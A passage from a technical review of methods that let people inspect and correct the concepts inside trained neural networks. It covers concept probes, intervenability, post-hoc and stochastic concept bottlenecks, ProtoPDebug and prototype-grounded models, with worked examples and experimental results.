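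$$\min_{z'} \; \lambda\, L_c\big(q(z'), c'\big) + d(z, z')$$

Here $L_c$ is the mismatch between the probe's output and the user's values, $d$ is Euclidean distance, and $\lambda$ sets how much the match matters compared with staying close to $z$. The program starts at $z' = z$ and follows the gradient until $z'$ stops changing.

With a linear probe and an exact match, one can do the calculation by hand. Suppose the layer has two numbers, the representation is $z = (1, -1)$ and the probe for "striped" is $w = (3, 4)$. The concept score is $3 - 4 = -1$, meaning "not striped". The user disagrees, and the score should be 2. It has to rise by 3, and the shortest way to get there is along $w$:

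$$z' = (1, -1) + \frac{3}{3^2 + 4^2}\,(3, 4) = (1.36, -0.52)$$

If the rest of the network is a final layer with weights $(1, 2)$, its output changes from $1 - 2 = -1$ to $1.36 - 1.04 = 0.32$, and this change of sign changes the decision.

A small $\lambda$ can stop the edit too early. If squared errors measure both the mismatch and the distance, $\lambda = 0.04$ gives $z' = (1.18, -0.76)$. The concept score is then 0.5 and the output is $-0.34$, so the decision does not change.

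$c'$ covers every concept on the list, to address Koh and colleagues' worry about changing one concept alone. It contains the user's values for the corrected concepts and the probe's own predictions for the others, so the optimization penalizes changes to those predictions. It does not penalize changes to properties that have no probe. Suppose a second probe, $(1, 0)$, measures "horse-shaped". The edit above would raise that score from 1 to 1.36. Holding it at 1 leaves only the second number free to change, so the result is $z' = (1, -0.25)$, with a "striped" score of 2 and an output of 0.5. This edit is longer, 0.75 instead of 0.6, but it leaves the "horse-shaped" score unchanged.

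In one of Laguna and colleagues' examples, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter, and changing a few concepts corrects it. In another, the network recognizes the grizzly, and changing its concepts turns the answer into "polar bear". The procedure uses the concept values the user sets, whether or not they are right.

### Measuring how well a network takes corrections

Laguna and colleagues call their measure intervenability. It is the average drop in the error on the answer when someone corrects the concepts:

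$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,c,y),\; c' \sim \pi}\Big[ L_y\big(g(h(x)), y\big) - L_y\big(g(z'), y\big) \Big]$$

Here $y$ is the true answer, $L_y$ is the error in predicting it, and $\pi$ is the rule for choosing corrections, such as replacing a random half of the predicted concepts with their true values. In the worked example, outputs of $-1$ and $0.32$ correspond to probabilities of 0.27 and 0.58. If the right answer is "yes", the usual logarithmic error falls from 1.31 to 0.55, so this image contributes 0.77.

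A low value can have several causes. The concepts may be irrelevant to the task, in which case a good network should ignore them. The representation may already match the true concepts so well that supplying them adds nothing. Or the network may rely on something other than these concepts.

Since the measure is differentiable, training can increase it. For each batch of labeled examples, the program replaces a random half of the concepts with their true values, edits the representations to match, and adjusts the weights of $g$ to reduce the error on the answer. It does not change $h$, because the probe would then no longer match the representations. Keeping $h$ fixed also leaves the original representations available for other tasks.

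### Animals, X-rays and a network that did not respond

A program made all the corrections in the experiments, using labels from the datasets. The experiments compared the untuned network, the fine-tuned one, a jointly trained concept bottleneck model and a bottleneck fitted to the already trained network. They also included two simpler kinds of fine-tuning as baselines. One trained the network to predict concepts alongside the answer, and the other fed the concepts into the later layers as extra inputs.

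The synthetic data had 50,000 examples and 30 concepts. When those concepts fully determined the answer, corrections helped the untuned network somewhat and the bottleneck model much more. Fine-tuning brought the network up to about the bottleneck's level. Corrections still had a clear effect when Laguna and colleagues cut the labeled set to 0.5% of its original size, or about 50 examples. In a second version, where the answer also depended on 90 hidden concepts, the untuned network beat the bottleneck model because it could use information missing from the concept list. Fine-tuning made the network easier to correct, and it kept its lead. The simpler kinds of fine-tuning did worse than no fine-tuning.

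On 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal, even the untuned network benefited from corrections, and the fine-tuned one overtook the bottleneck models. This was an easy test because, as in the bird data, all animals of the same kind share the same concept labels, of which there are 85 here. The method also worked on two collections of everyday photographs, for which GPT-3 generated the concepts and CLIP labeled the images. The network there came from Stable Diffusion, an image generator too large for the researchers to retrain as a bottleneck model.

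The chest X-rays were harder, and correcting the concepts did not improve the untuned network's answers on either collection, from hospitals in Boston and Stanford. This is surprising because the correct concept values almost determine the answer. The task was to say whether an image showed any finding, and the 13 concepts included fracture, edema and pneumonia.

After fine-tuning, the network responded to corrections better than the concept bottleneck model did. On the Boston images, fine-tuning also improved its performance before any correction, raising its AUROC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one) from 0.789 to 0.808. On the bird photographs, however, the fine-tuned network was visibly worse than the original until it received corrections.

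The choice of distance also matters. With cosine distance, which compares only the directions of two representations, corrections slightly lowered the untuned network's AUROC on the animals. A larger $\lambda$ made corrections more effective, but on the synthetic data many edited representations already lay outside the normal range at $\lambda = 0.4$. The main experiments used $\lambda = 0.8$, so $g$ probably often received representations unlike any that a real input produces.

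### Reading a concept that the network ignores

A probe can find a concept that does not affect the decision. If the final layer in the worked example had weights $(4, -3)$ instead, the probe would detect "striped" just as well and the edit would be the same, but the output would be 7 both before and after the edit. These weights are at right angles to the probe's direction, so moving along that direction does not change the output.

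Editing the representation and observing the output reveals such cases, and the X-ray network may be one of them. Laguna and colleagues suggest that its predictions did not rely strongly on the listed findings. A poor probe could also be part of the explanation. The X-ray probe had an average AUROC of 0.743, slightly above the 0.716 that was enough on the synthetic data, but many of the findings are rare and so harder to detect reliably than the average implies.

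Fine-tuning trains the later layers to respond to the concepts, so a response in the test afterwards is not evidence that the original network used them. This may not matter to a doctor who wants a system that can be corrected, but an auditor who wants to know what the deployed network relies on can use only the result from before fine-tuning.

A changed output isn't conclusive either. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit may do more collateral damage to the representation, and that this damage could be what changed the output. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) therefore scores edits on completeness (how fully they change the target concept) and selectivity (how well they leave other properties alone). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, so an edit with completeness 0.9 and selectivity 0.3 gets 0.45,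 below the ordinary average of 0.6.

The quality of the probe limits all of these methods. In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026), three ways of editing a small language model through a probe became unstable on tasks where the probe's accuracy was about 70%, compared with over 90% on the other tasks.

Control edits help to distinguish the effect of changing a concept from the effect of disturbing the network. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) compares its edits with no edit, random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target. In Shi and colleagues' bottleneck, raising the values of the concepts present in each image increased accuracy on ImageNet from 81.7% to 87.1%. As a control, they shuffled the link between labels and concepts while keeping the number of raised values per image the same, so that any remaining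 gain couldn't come from the concepts' meaning.

Intervenability is partly protected against random damage because it counts only improvements, and random damage seldom improves answers. But it can't separate a concept from others entangled with it, since those may also help to identify a zebra.

### Replacing the last layer

Laguna and colleagues leave the network's structure unchanged and correct its answers one input at a time. An earlier method, from *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022), changes the structure so that a user can correct every future answer at once. It removes the network's final layer, converts each representation into concept values, and trains a new linear layer on those values alone.

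Each concept has a vector $c_i$, which can be a concept activation vector fitted to 50 pairs of examples. The concept's value is

$$\frac{f(x) \cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i \rVert^2}$$

where $f(x)$ is the representation. For $f(x) = (1, -1)$ and $c_i = (3, 4)$, this gives $-1/25 = -0.04$. Where nobody has labeled examples, CLIP can turn the word "stripes" directly into a vector, because it maps text and images into the same space. The training of the new layer favors weights of zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

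A hybrid version adds a second linear layer, called the residual, which takes the original representation as input and compensates for what the concepts miss. The table shows how much performance each version loses. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, respectively.

| Task | Original network | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
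| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
| Bird species, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

With just eight concepts, the concepts-only model roughly matched the original on the first skin dataset but scored 0.085 lower on the second, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe it as matching on both. On CIFAR-100, a longer list of concepts from CLIP raised accuracy from 52% to 60%.

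Correcting single cases works poorly in these models. Laguna and colleagues found that correcting a post-hoc bottleneck's concepts made its answers worse on the synthetic data with hidden concepts, and either had little effect or made them worse on the X-rays. They suspect leakage is the cause. The residual didn't help, presumably because it reads the original representation, which the correction leaves unchanged.

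### Thirty people prune a classifier

The new last layer is attractive mainly because a person can read and change its weights. Suppose every training photograph of a table also has a dog in it, and the class "table" has weights of 2 for "dog", 1 for "legs" and 1 for "wood". Pruning sets the weight for "dog" to 0. This puts "table" at a disadvantage against other classes, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also tried scaling up the remaining weights to restore the original total, which here makes "legs" and "wood" 2 each.

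In the first experiment, a program pruned the concept known to be misleading in each of ten such scenarios, where the test images lacked that concept. Pruning alone raised accuracy from 65.6% to 68.6%, and pruning with rescaling raised it to 75.0%. Retraining the last layer reached 85.9%, but it requires images from the test setting, which pruning does not. With rescaling, the hybrid gained 5.8 points instead of 9.3, probably because its residual could still detect the pruned concept.

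Thirty volunteers, all machine learning practitioners or researchers, then chose which concepts to remove in nine scenarios each. In one scenario, every keyboard in the training photographs appeared with a cat. The volunteers saw the task and chose from the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class. Nobody told them what the misleading feature was or how accurate the model was before or after their edits.

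The volunteers removed 3.65 concepts per scenario on average and took 34 seconds. The table gives accuracy on the affected class.

| Edit | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.2% |
| Random concepts | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Concepts chosen by volunteers | 71.9% | 73.6% |
| Best concepts, chosen using test images | 74.0% | 76.6% |
| Retraining on test-setting images | 82.4% | 85.6% |

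Randomly pruning the same number of concepts lowered accuracy, so the gain came from the volunteers' choices. Every volunteer improved accuracy on average across the nine scenarios, though only eight improved it in all of them. This is better evidence than a simulation, because people had to find the mistake without the labels. However, the task suited them because anyone can see that a cat is not part of a keyboard. A misleading cue in an X-ray may be harder to recognize because it can look like a medical sign. The figures also exclude the other classes, for which the edits may have lowered accuracy.

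In 2024, Midavaine, Cánez Ildefonso and colleagues, in *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed that the conversion preserves performance and doesn't require labeled concept data. They could not reproduce the claim that it lets a user edit the whole model, so the pruning results remain promising but unconfirmed.

### When "striped" no longer means striped

Pruning also assumes that each concept vector represents the concept it is named after. However, even random vectors can preserve a network's original answers. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that models with real concepts did only slightly better on CIFAR-100 than models with the same number of random vectors.

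They then tested concepts directly, using drawings of single shapes whose color, texture and outline they knew. When they learned the concept vectors from images of a very different style, the concept predictions on the drawings were 77% accurate, but the trained last layer still classified every drawing correctly. When they replaced that layer with the true rule linking concepts to classes, classification accuracy fell to 21%. The trained layer had learned to infer the class from concept values that were often wrong, so a user who set "striped" to its true value might well make the answer worse.

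Labels written by another model caused the same problem. With concept labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the trained layer was again right every time, while the true rule scored 4%, barely above the 2.8% expected from guessing. Random errors did far less harm because they cancel out. With a quarter of the true labels flipped at random, the learned concepts were still 98% accurate. But if a model labels "boat" whenever it detects water, the concept vector learns that repeated error.

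Schmalwasser and colleagues test how well concepts borrowed from another dataset will transfer, without needing concept labels for the new task. They train a classifier to tell the borrowed images from the task's own. The more easily it succeeds, the worse the concepts are likely to transfer. In their tests, this measure correlated with the actual errors at above 0.9.

### Spreading one correction to related concepts

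The methods so far leave, or try to leave, the other concepts unchanged when one is corrected. This wastes information when concepts are related, since a bird's striped chest is also evidence about its sides. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, freeze a trained concept bottleneck model and add a small module that learns how its concepts vary together.

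The model treats the concepts' scores (logits) as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution with mean $\mu$, which the original model supplies, and covariance $\Sigma$, which the new module supplies. When the user sets the scores of some concepts $S$ to $\eta'_S$, the expected scores of the remaining concepts $R$ become

$$\bar{\mu}_R = \mu_R + \Sigma_{R,S}\, \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\, (\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

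The earlier bird had probabilities of 0.2 for "striped chest" and 0.6 for "plain sides", which correspond to scores of about $-1.4$ and $0.4$. Let the variance of "striped chest" be 2 and its covariance with "plain sides" be $-1$. If the birder confirms only the stripes and the model sets that score to 3, the score for "plain sides" becomes $0.4 + \frac{-1}{2}(3 + 1.4) = -1.8$. If we ignore the remaining uncertainty, the probability of "plain sides" falls from 0.6 to 0.14.

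On the bird dataset, the module raised accuracy before any corrections from 67.4% to 68.4%. Average accuracy over the full range of corrections, from none to all, rose from 95.5% to 96.8%. Training the module took about 12 minutes, compared with two hours for the original model. A variant trained with simulated corrections averaged 97.0%, but its training took almost four hours, longer than training a full stochastic model from scratch. The full model averaged 96.7% but still improved more with the first few corrections.

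Hoffmann and colleagues tested the method only on bird data. Birds of the same species share labels, which favors the method because it makes the links between concepts more reliable than they would be in individual animals. On an unusual bird, spreading a correct answer to linked concepts could introduce new errors. Switching the module off restores the original predictions exactly, which Hoffmann and colleagues see as an advantage where a regulator has already approved the model.

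### Adapters for language models

Text has no agreed list of attributes to label. *Concept Layers* (2025) gives a small demonstration of editing a concept in a text classifier. Turning down "Economy" in a classifier of Yelp reviews changed its predictions for some complaints about overpriced attractions from negative to positive. These examples don't show how often such edits work.

*Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) tests a larger design, which attaches small modules to several layers of a pretrained language model. Each module turns the representation of every token (a word or piece of one) into a short list of concept values. It then multiplies each value by a gate between 0 and 1, which can suppress that value for that token. The model combines the gated values across tokens and layers and predicts from them alone. It learns the concepts without labels,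 and other language models name them afterwards from the phrases that activate them most.

Ranjbar and colleagues tested the adapters on four tasks. On classifying 28 emotions in online comments, adding adapters lowered the F1 score averaged over emotions from 0.523 to 0.459, with the largest losses on rare emotions. The score was 0.509 when the adapters were attached to a model that had already been trained for the task and then frozen. Performance on classifying news topics stayed about the same, and the F1 score for toxic comments fell only from 0.716 to 0.708. On filling in a missing verb, the share of exact matches fell from 52.7% to 50.8%.

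To check that the model uses its concepts, Ranjbar and colleagues set the ten values that most supported an emotion to zero. The emotion's probability fell by 0.283 on average, compared with 0.001 when they zeroed ten random values. This is little evidence that the values are meaningful, because the program picks the ten that contribute most to the answer, so removing them is almost bound to lower it. A control model trained without the terms that encourage distinct concepts showed an even larger drop of 0.371. Ranjbar and colleagues caution that the test measures how much the model relies on a value and doesn't establish that the value is a clean concept.

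An experiment on bias comes closest to a correction. Toxicity classifiers often react to the mere mention of an identity group. With the rest of the model frozen, a program learned how much to strengthen or weaken each concept for each label, and slightly adjusted each label's baseline. Afterwards, swapping one identity term for another changed the toxicity score by 0.236 on average, down from 0.448. The F1 score for toxicity fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

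No person chose which concepts to weaken. Ranjbar and colleagues leave user editing and suppression of concepts to future work, along with extending the method from single missing words to longer generated text.

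## Exemplars: checking and correcting what a concept means

Most of the corrections described so far rely on a concept's name. A birder who sets "striped chest" to 1 assumes the value depends on stripes on the chest, but it might depend on the branches the species usually sits on. Testing the concept's accuracy won't expose this if the same branches appear in the test photographs. Exemplars can expose it because they show the pieces of images that the network treats as the concept.

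### How a part-prototype network compares patches

A part-prototype network (ProtoPNet), a design from 2019, classifies an image by comparing its parts with parts learned in training. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues, 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a way for users to correct such networks.

In their version, the first layers turn a photograph into a 7-by-7 grid of representations. Each is a list of 128 numbers that describes roughly one patch of the photograph. The network also stores two prototypes per class, which are lists of the same length. It measures how well a patch $q$ matches a prototype $p$ by the prototype's activation:

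$$\text{act}(p,q) = \log\big(\lVert p-q\rVert^2 + 1\big) - \log\big(\lVert p-q\rVert^2 + \epsilon\big)$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ keeps the result finite when the patch and the prototype are identical. The activation is high when the patch is close to the prototype and falls towards zero as the distance grows. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest activation anywhere in the photograph. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these activations. During most of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and $-0.5$ for every other class.

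Suppose every training photograph of a crested auklet has a blue square in it, and the network has learned the square as its auklet prototype. Its albatross prototype is a wing. The network then receives a photograph of an albatross with a blue square in the corner. The square is at a squared distance of 0.01 from the auklet prototype, which gives an activation of 4.6. The wing is at a squared distance of 0.25 from the albatross prototype, which gives an activation of 1.6. The auklet scores $4.6 - 0.8 = 3.8$ and the albatross $1.6 - 2.3 = -0.7$, so the network classifies the bird as an auklet.

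The training encourages this mistake. One term in the loss pulls a class's prototypes towards patches in that class's images, and another pushes them away from patches in images of other classes. Neither term distinguishes birds from backgrounds, so a prototype of a patch of sky scores well on both if that patch is common in photographs of one species and rare in the rest.

The design lets a person see the mistake. For each prototype, the program can show how much it contributed to a score and a heat map of where it activates. ProtoPNets also normally replace each prototype periodically with the nearest patch from a training image, so that the prototype can be shown as a picture. Bontempelli and colleagues turned this step off because it drew prototypes towards confounders. Their users therefore judged a prototype by the training images that activated it most.

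### Marking a prototype to forget or to keep

Deleting the blue-square prototype may not correct the network. Retraining the whole network afterwards could let another prototype learn the square. Retraining only the final weights would force the network to rely on its remaining prototypes, which may not be very useful because the square was available when they were trained. In one test, both of a class's prototypes had learned the square, so deleting them would have left the class with none.

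ProtoPDebug remembers what the user rejected. Each round has four steps:

1. For each prototype, the program shows the training images that activate it most, with the matching area highlighted.
2. The user marks highlighted areas that are confounders and, optionally, areas that are particularly good.
3. The program cuts out the box containing 95% of the activation and computes its representation. It adds this to a list of forbidden exemplars $F_y$ or valid exemplars $V_y$ for class $y$. The user can also forbid an exemplar for all classes.
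4. The program fine-tunes the network, and the next round begins. The process ends when the user finds no more confounders.

Fine-tuning minimizes the usual loss $\ell$ plus two new terms:

$$\ell \;+\; \frac{\lambda_f}{v}\sum_{y} \max_{p \in P_y,\, f \in F_y} \text{act}(p,f) \;-\; \frac{\lambda_r}{v}\sum_{y} \min_{p \in P_y,\, u \in V_y} \text{act}(p,u)$$

Here $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, and $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ set the strength of the two terms. The first term penalizes the closest match between any of the class's prototypes and any forbidden exemplar. In the example, it pushes the auklet prototype away from the blue square. At a squared distance of 4, the activation on the square is only 0.2. If nothing else in the photograph matches that prototype better, the albatross now has the higher score, 1.5 to $-0.6$. The square stays on the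 forbidden list, so any other prototype that moves towards it gets the same penalty.

The second term rewards the network for matching the valid exemplars. Because it raises the weakest match, it pulls every prototype of a class towards every valid exemplar, even if one exemplar shows a bill and another a wing. This would be a problem if the term had full weight, but Bontempelli and colleagues gave it a small weight or none.

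These terms in ProtoPDebug are penalties rather than strict rules, so the network is likely to follow a correction but may still match something the user has forbidden. Teso and colleagues list "always honoring feedback" among their design principles because people may stop giving feedback to a system that disregards it.

### Colored squares, natural backgrounds and X-rays

The first experiment used photographs of five bird species. The researchers added a colored square to the training images of three species, using a different color for each, and left the test images clean. ProtoPDebug received one cut-out of each square and performed as well as a network trained without squares. The rival method, IAIA-BL, learns from masks that each mark the relevant pixels of a single image. With three masks it did no better than an uncorrected network, and even with a mask for every training image it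 performed worse than ProtoPDebug, which forbids a square wherever it appears. The experiment involved no users, and the confounders were easy to specify because the researchers had added them.

The second experiment used real backgrounds and feedback from people. Bontempelli and colleagues picked the five bird species for which the background misled the network most. In each round, ten new participants looked at highlighted patches and said whether each covered part of the bird or only background. The participants were recruited online and had no special training. The program treated a patch as a confounder if at least 80% of them called it background.

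In the first round, 19 of 97 patches were background, compared with 6 of 74 in the second and 3 of 78 in the third, by which time every prototype passed. Some new confounders appeared between rounds. For example, one class began to rely on the sea after the first correction. Participants took six seconds per image on average and agreed with one another 96% of the time.

The average F1 score, which combines the share of a species' photographs the network finds with how often it is right when it names that species, rose from 0.56 to 0.69. Scores improved for all five species, but most of the gain came from two, whose scores each rose by 0.26. In the prototypes' most active areas, the share of activation that fell on the bird rose from 68% to 90%.

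This is good evidence that ordinary people can supply useful corrections to a network's exemplars. But participants only had to tell a bird from a background, not decide whether a patch showed the feature that distinguishes one flycatcher from another. The researchers had also selected the species for their confounders, which left unusual room for improvement.

The third experiment tested COVID-19 detection in chest X-rays. Earlier research had found that classifiers trained on these images relied on written annotations and traces of how hospitals took the pictures. The training set had 7,390 negative and 250 positive images, and the test images came from different collections. After three rounds of corrections, F1 rose from 0.26 to 0.54. Without the "keep" term, the final score was only 0.40.

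The researchers gave this feedback themselves and marked only obvious confounders, such as arms, elbows and areas outside the body. They did not ask a radiologist which parts of the lungs the network should use. An F1 of 0.54 is also far too low for diagnosis. The result therefore shows that removing shortcuts helps, but not that the remaining prototypes are medically sound.

### Grouping objects before anyone names them

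ProtoPDebug starts from a trained classifier, while *Neural Concept Binder* (Stammer et al., 2024) starts from unlabeled images. Its system proposes concepts, which a person then inspects and reorganizes.

The first component, the soft binder, learns by compressing and reconstructing images. It represents each object in a scene as a list of numbers divided into blocks. Ideally, each block describes one property, such as color or shape. The second component, the hard binder, groups the values in each block into clusters. For each cluster, it stores an average and several real examples, all tagged with a concept number. To describe a new object, it finds the nearest stored entry for each block and uses that entry's concept number. On images of simple geometric objects, this replaces 2,048 numbers with at most 16 concept numbers, one per block.

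The concept numbers have no names, so a person has to work out their meaning from the exemplars. The binder offers four ways to do this:

- The user can look at examples of a concept.
- They can compare examples of two concepts.
- They can ask which concepts lie close together.
- They can swap a concept in one object and have the system redraw the picture. If changing a number in block 2 turns a cube into a sphere, block 2 probably encodes shape.

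In one trained system, a block that encoded color had two concepts that both seemed to mean "purple" and a third whose examples shared no clear color.

A user can merge, delete or add concepts without retraining. Suppose the color block has just two numbers and the hard binder has stored two purples, $(1, 0)$ as concept 9 and $(0.8, 0.4)$ as concept 10. A new object at $(0.85, 0.3)$ is closer to the second entry, so it gets concept 10. If the user merges the two purples, the second entry keeps its position but is renumbered 9, so the object becomes concept 9 too. Deleting a concept reassigns its objects to the nearest remaining entry rather than leaving them unlabeled. If the user deleted the second entry here, the object would also become concept 9, but if there were no other purple, it might become "blue".

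Grouping loses little information. A simple classifier trained on 2,000 labeled objects identified objects' properties with 97.3% accuracy from the concept numbers and 98.9% from the original values. With only 20 labeled objects, accuracy was higher from the concept numbers (88.6%) than from the original values (79.1%).

Stammer and colleagues tested revisions on Sudoku puzzles in which pictures of objects replaced the digits, so a yellow sphere might stand for 1. The system learned which concepts went with each digit from up to ten example pictures per digit, then passed its reading of the 51 filled cells to an ordinary Sudoku solver. A single misread cell can make the puzzle unsolvable. A system that read each cell correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would read all 51 correctly only 60% of the time. The table gives the share of puzzles solved.

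| Scenes | Revision | 1 example | 3 examples | 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and color vary | None | 6.1% | 47.3% | 63.2% |
| Shape and color vary | GPT-4 | 34.6% | 48.3% | 61.8% |
| Shape and color vary | Simulated user | 54.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% |
| Size and material vary too | None | 0.0% | 12.4% | 38.2% |
| Size and material vary too | GPT-4 | 1.1% | 16.2% | 27.8% |
| Size and material vary too | Simulated user | 3.2% | 36.2% | 49.0% |

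The "human" revisions in this experiment were simulated. A program trained a decision tree to predict the objects' true properties from the concepts, then deleted the concepts that contributed little to the tree's predictions. It did not look at exemplars or merge concepts. The GPT-4 revisions are closer to a test of inspection, because GPT-4 described each exemplar picture in words. A program then deleted concepts whose exemplars had no property in common and merged concepts that shared one. On the harder scenes, GPT-4 described the pictures inconsistently and the program deleted too much. Current models would probably describe them better.

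The averages come from three training runs that differed widely, with standard deviations often above 20 points and as high as 43. The simulated user's advantage is consistent across the table, but its size is very uncertain.

### Giving each named concept a set of pictures

A concept bottleneck model names its concepts but doesn't show what they look like. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot et al., 2026) combines these named concepts with the pictures used in part-prototype networks, which don't name the concepts they show. A user can then check what the model has learned as "striped" before correcting it.

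The model first cuts an image into parts, usually with a segmentation network, and compares each part with its stored prototypes. Each prototype has a row in a table that gives its picture and its concepts. A part takes on the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. If $q(j \mid x_i)$ is the weight that part $x_i$ gives to prototype $j$, and $\pi_{j,l}$ is the probability of concept $l$ in that prototype's row, then the probability that the part has the concept is

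$$p(c_l \mid x_i) = \sum_j q(j \mid x_i)\,\pi_{j,l}$$

Suppose a table has three prototypes, which show the flanks of a zebra, a horse and a tiger. For one part of a photograph, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. "Striped" is 1 for the zebra and tiger and 0 for the horse, so its probability is $0.67 + 0.09 = 0.76$. The model rounds this to "yes" before predicting the answer, which reduces leakage. In this model, "striped" means "looks like the flank of this zebra or this tiger", and a user can see both pictures.

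Two precautions keep the pictures consistent with the computation. Halfway through training, the program replaces each prototype with the most similar part of a training image. It also computes each prototype's representation from its picture, so the representation can't contain anything that isn't in the picture.

A user can correct the table by changing a prototype's concepts, deleting a prototype or adding a new one, which affects all future images. They can also correct a single image by telling the model that a part doesn't resemble a certain prototype. Correcting one concept can work the same way. If the user says that the part in the example is not striped, the model can drop the zebra and the tiger, which leaves the horse with all the weight. The part then also gets the horse's other concepts, so if the horse's row includes "brown" and the animal is a gray donkey, correcting "striped"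 makes the color wrong.

In experiments on images of birds, where concepts are strongly related, corrections that spread through the prototypes raised concept accuracy more than ordinary corrections did. On photographs of celebrities' faces, where concepts are less closely related, ordinary corrections worked better.

To test corrections to the table, Colamonaco and colleagues took a set of handwritten digits and mislabeled 30% of the 3s as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then had the wrong concept, such as a 3 labeled "1". Deleting the wrong prototypes raised concept accuracy on clean test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabeling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The experiment did not include users, although anyone who can read digits could spot these mistakes. In medical images, the person checking the table would need to recognize each concept in a small fragment.

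The added transparency reduces accuracy only slightly. The model identified 63.4% of birds correctly, compared with 63.6% for a standard concept bottleneck model. On faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the standard model, and its final-task accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 84.0%.

The bird results are less informative about checking a concept's meaning, because that version treated each photograph as a single part. A user who looks up "striped chest" would see whole birds, with nothing to indicate that the chest matters. That version also needed 350 prototypes. With the usual 112 bird attributes, the table would have 39,200 entries to check.

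### When the pictures mislead

Exemplars work only if the network matches images on the same features the user notices. A network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two lists can be close because of lighting or texture that a person would ignore. Heat maps add to the problem because the value in each grid cell can depend on a larger area of the photograph than the patch it highlights. Computing a prototype's representation from its picture ensures that the network uses only what is in the picture, but that can still include details the user doesn't notice.

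Stammer and colleagues respond by inspecting similarity directly. If the binder places two concepts close together but a person sees no resemblance, the soft binder has probably failed to separate the properties. On the harder Sudoku scenes, leaving out the systems that failed this check raised the share of puzzles solved with ten examples from 49.0% to 72.7%. The check helps people choose which system to use, but it doesn't repair the ones that fail.

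A few exemplars can also fit several concepts. Three pictures of large purple metal cubes could illustrate "large", "purple", "metal", "cube" or any combination of these. Choosing exemplars at random only partly solves this. Suppose the intended concept is "purple", and objects come in two sizes, two materials and three shapes, all equally common. Three random purple objects will share at least one other property half the time. For five objects the chance is 13%, and for ten it is below 1%. Real photographs have many more properties that could match by accident.

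Choosing examples that differ in everything except the intended property is more efficient, and comparing two concepts or redrawing an object can rule out other interpretations. But sometimes the concept itself is mixed. In one of Stammer and colleagues' systems, one concept covered red objects and some gray ones, and another covered blue, green and purple objects. More examples would reveal the mixture but wouldn't give the concept a clear meaning.

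The same ambiguity affects corrections. A user who forbids a patch of blue sky means "don't use the background", but the program receives only the patch's representation. If the species has blue feathers, pushing prototypes away from that patch might also push them away from the feathers. If the user also marked a patch of feathers as one to keep, that would counteract this effect.

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied methods that explain a trained network with a separate set of labeled images, as concept activation vectors do. They found that different image sets led to very different explanations of the same network, and that the concepts were often harder to learn than the classes they were supposed to explain. If a network recognizes zebras more reliably than stripes, explaining "zebra" in terms of "striped" relies on the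 concept it recognizes less reliably. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easy to learn.

Prototype-grounded models avoid one of these problems by taking their exemplars from their training images. But if every training image of a concept contains the same confounder, all of the concept's prototypes may contain it too, and a user has no counterexample unless they bring one from outside the training set.

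People can also check only a limited number of concepts. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiments with human participants, explanations became much less useful beyond 32 concepts. The experiments tested explanations rather than prototype tables, but they suggest that few people could make good use of 350 prototypes at once. Colamonaco and colleagues acknowledge that more prototypes make the model more accurate but harder to verify.

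Finally, when exemplars don't match a concept's name, the reason may be that the person's list of concepts is incomplete, not that the network is wrong. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) defines frustration as a contradiction that arises when a missing concept creates relationships among the known ones that the existing list cannot make consistent. For example, if the list has only "sea animal" and "land animal", a network that places dolphins close to cows seems wrong, but adding "mammal" explains the placement.

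Parisini and colleagues compare the geometry of human-labeled concepts with that of representations a large pretrained model learned without those labels. They detected frustration in synthetic data and in real language and vision tasks. Adding the missing concept to an interpretable model reorganized its other concepts and brought them closer to the pretrained model's representations. An odd grouping of exemplars can therefore call for a new concept. Deleting the dolphin from the cow's group would remove the evidence that one was missing.

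## Logic tensor networks: querying a network in logic and imposing rules on it

Correcting concepts or their exemplars doesn't help when the mistake lies in the step from concepts to answer. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, write that step as a logical rule. A user can measure how closely a trained network follows the rule, and can train the network further to follow a different one.

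The method adapts logic tensor networks, a framework from 2016 that turns logical formulas into functions that gradient descent can optimize. The original framework trains a network on data and rules together. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez start from a network that has already learned from data, then go through a cycle:

1. The user supplies example images for a concept, and a program trains a linear probe on them, just as for a concept activation vector. The probe usually reads the last layer before the classifier.
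2. The probe's output, a number between 0 and 1, becomes a predicate such as Stripe(x). The network's output for a class becomes a predicate too, such as Zebra(x).
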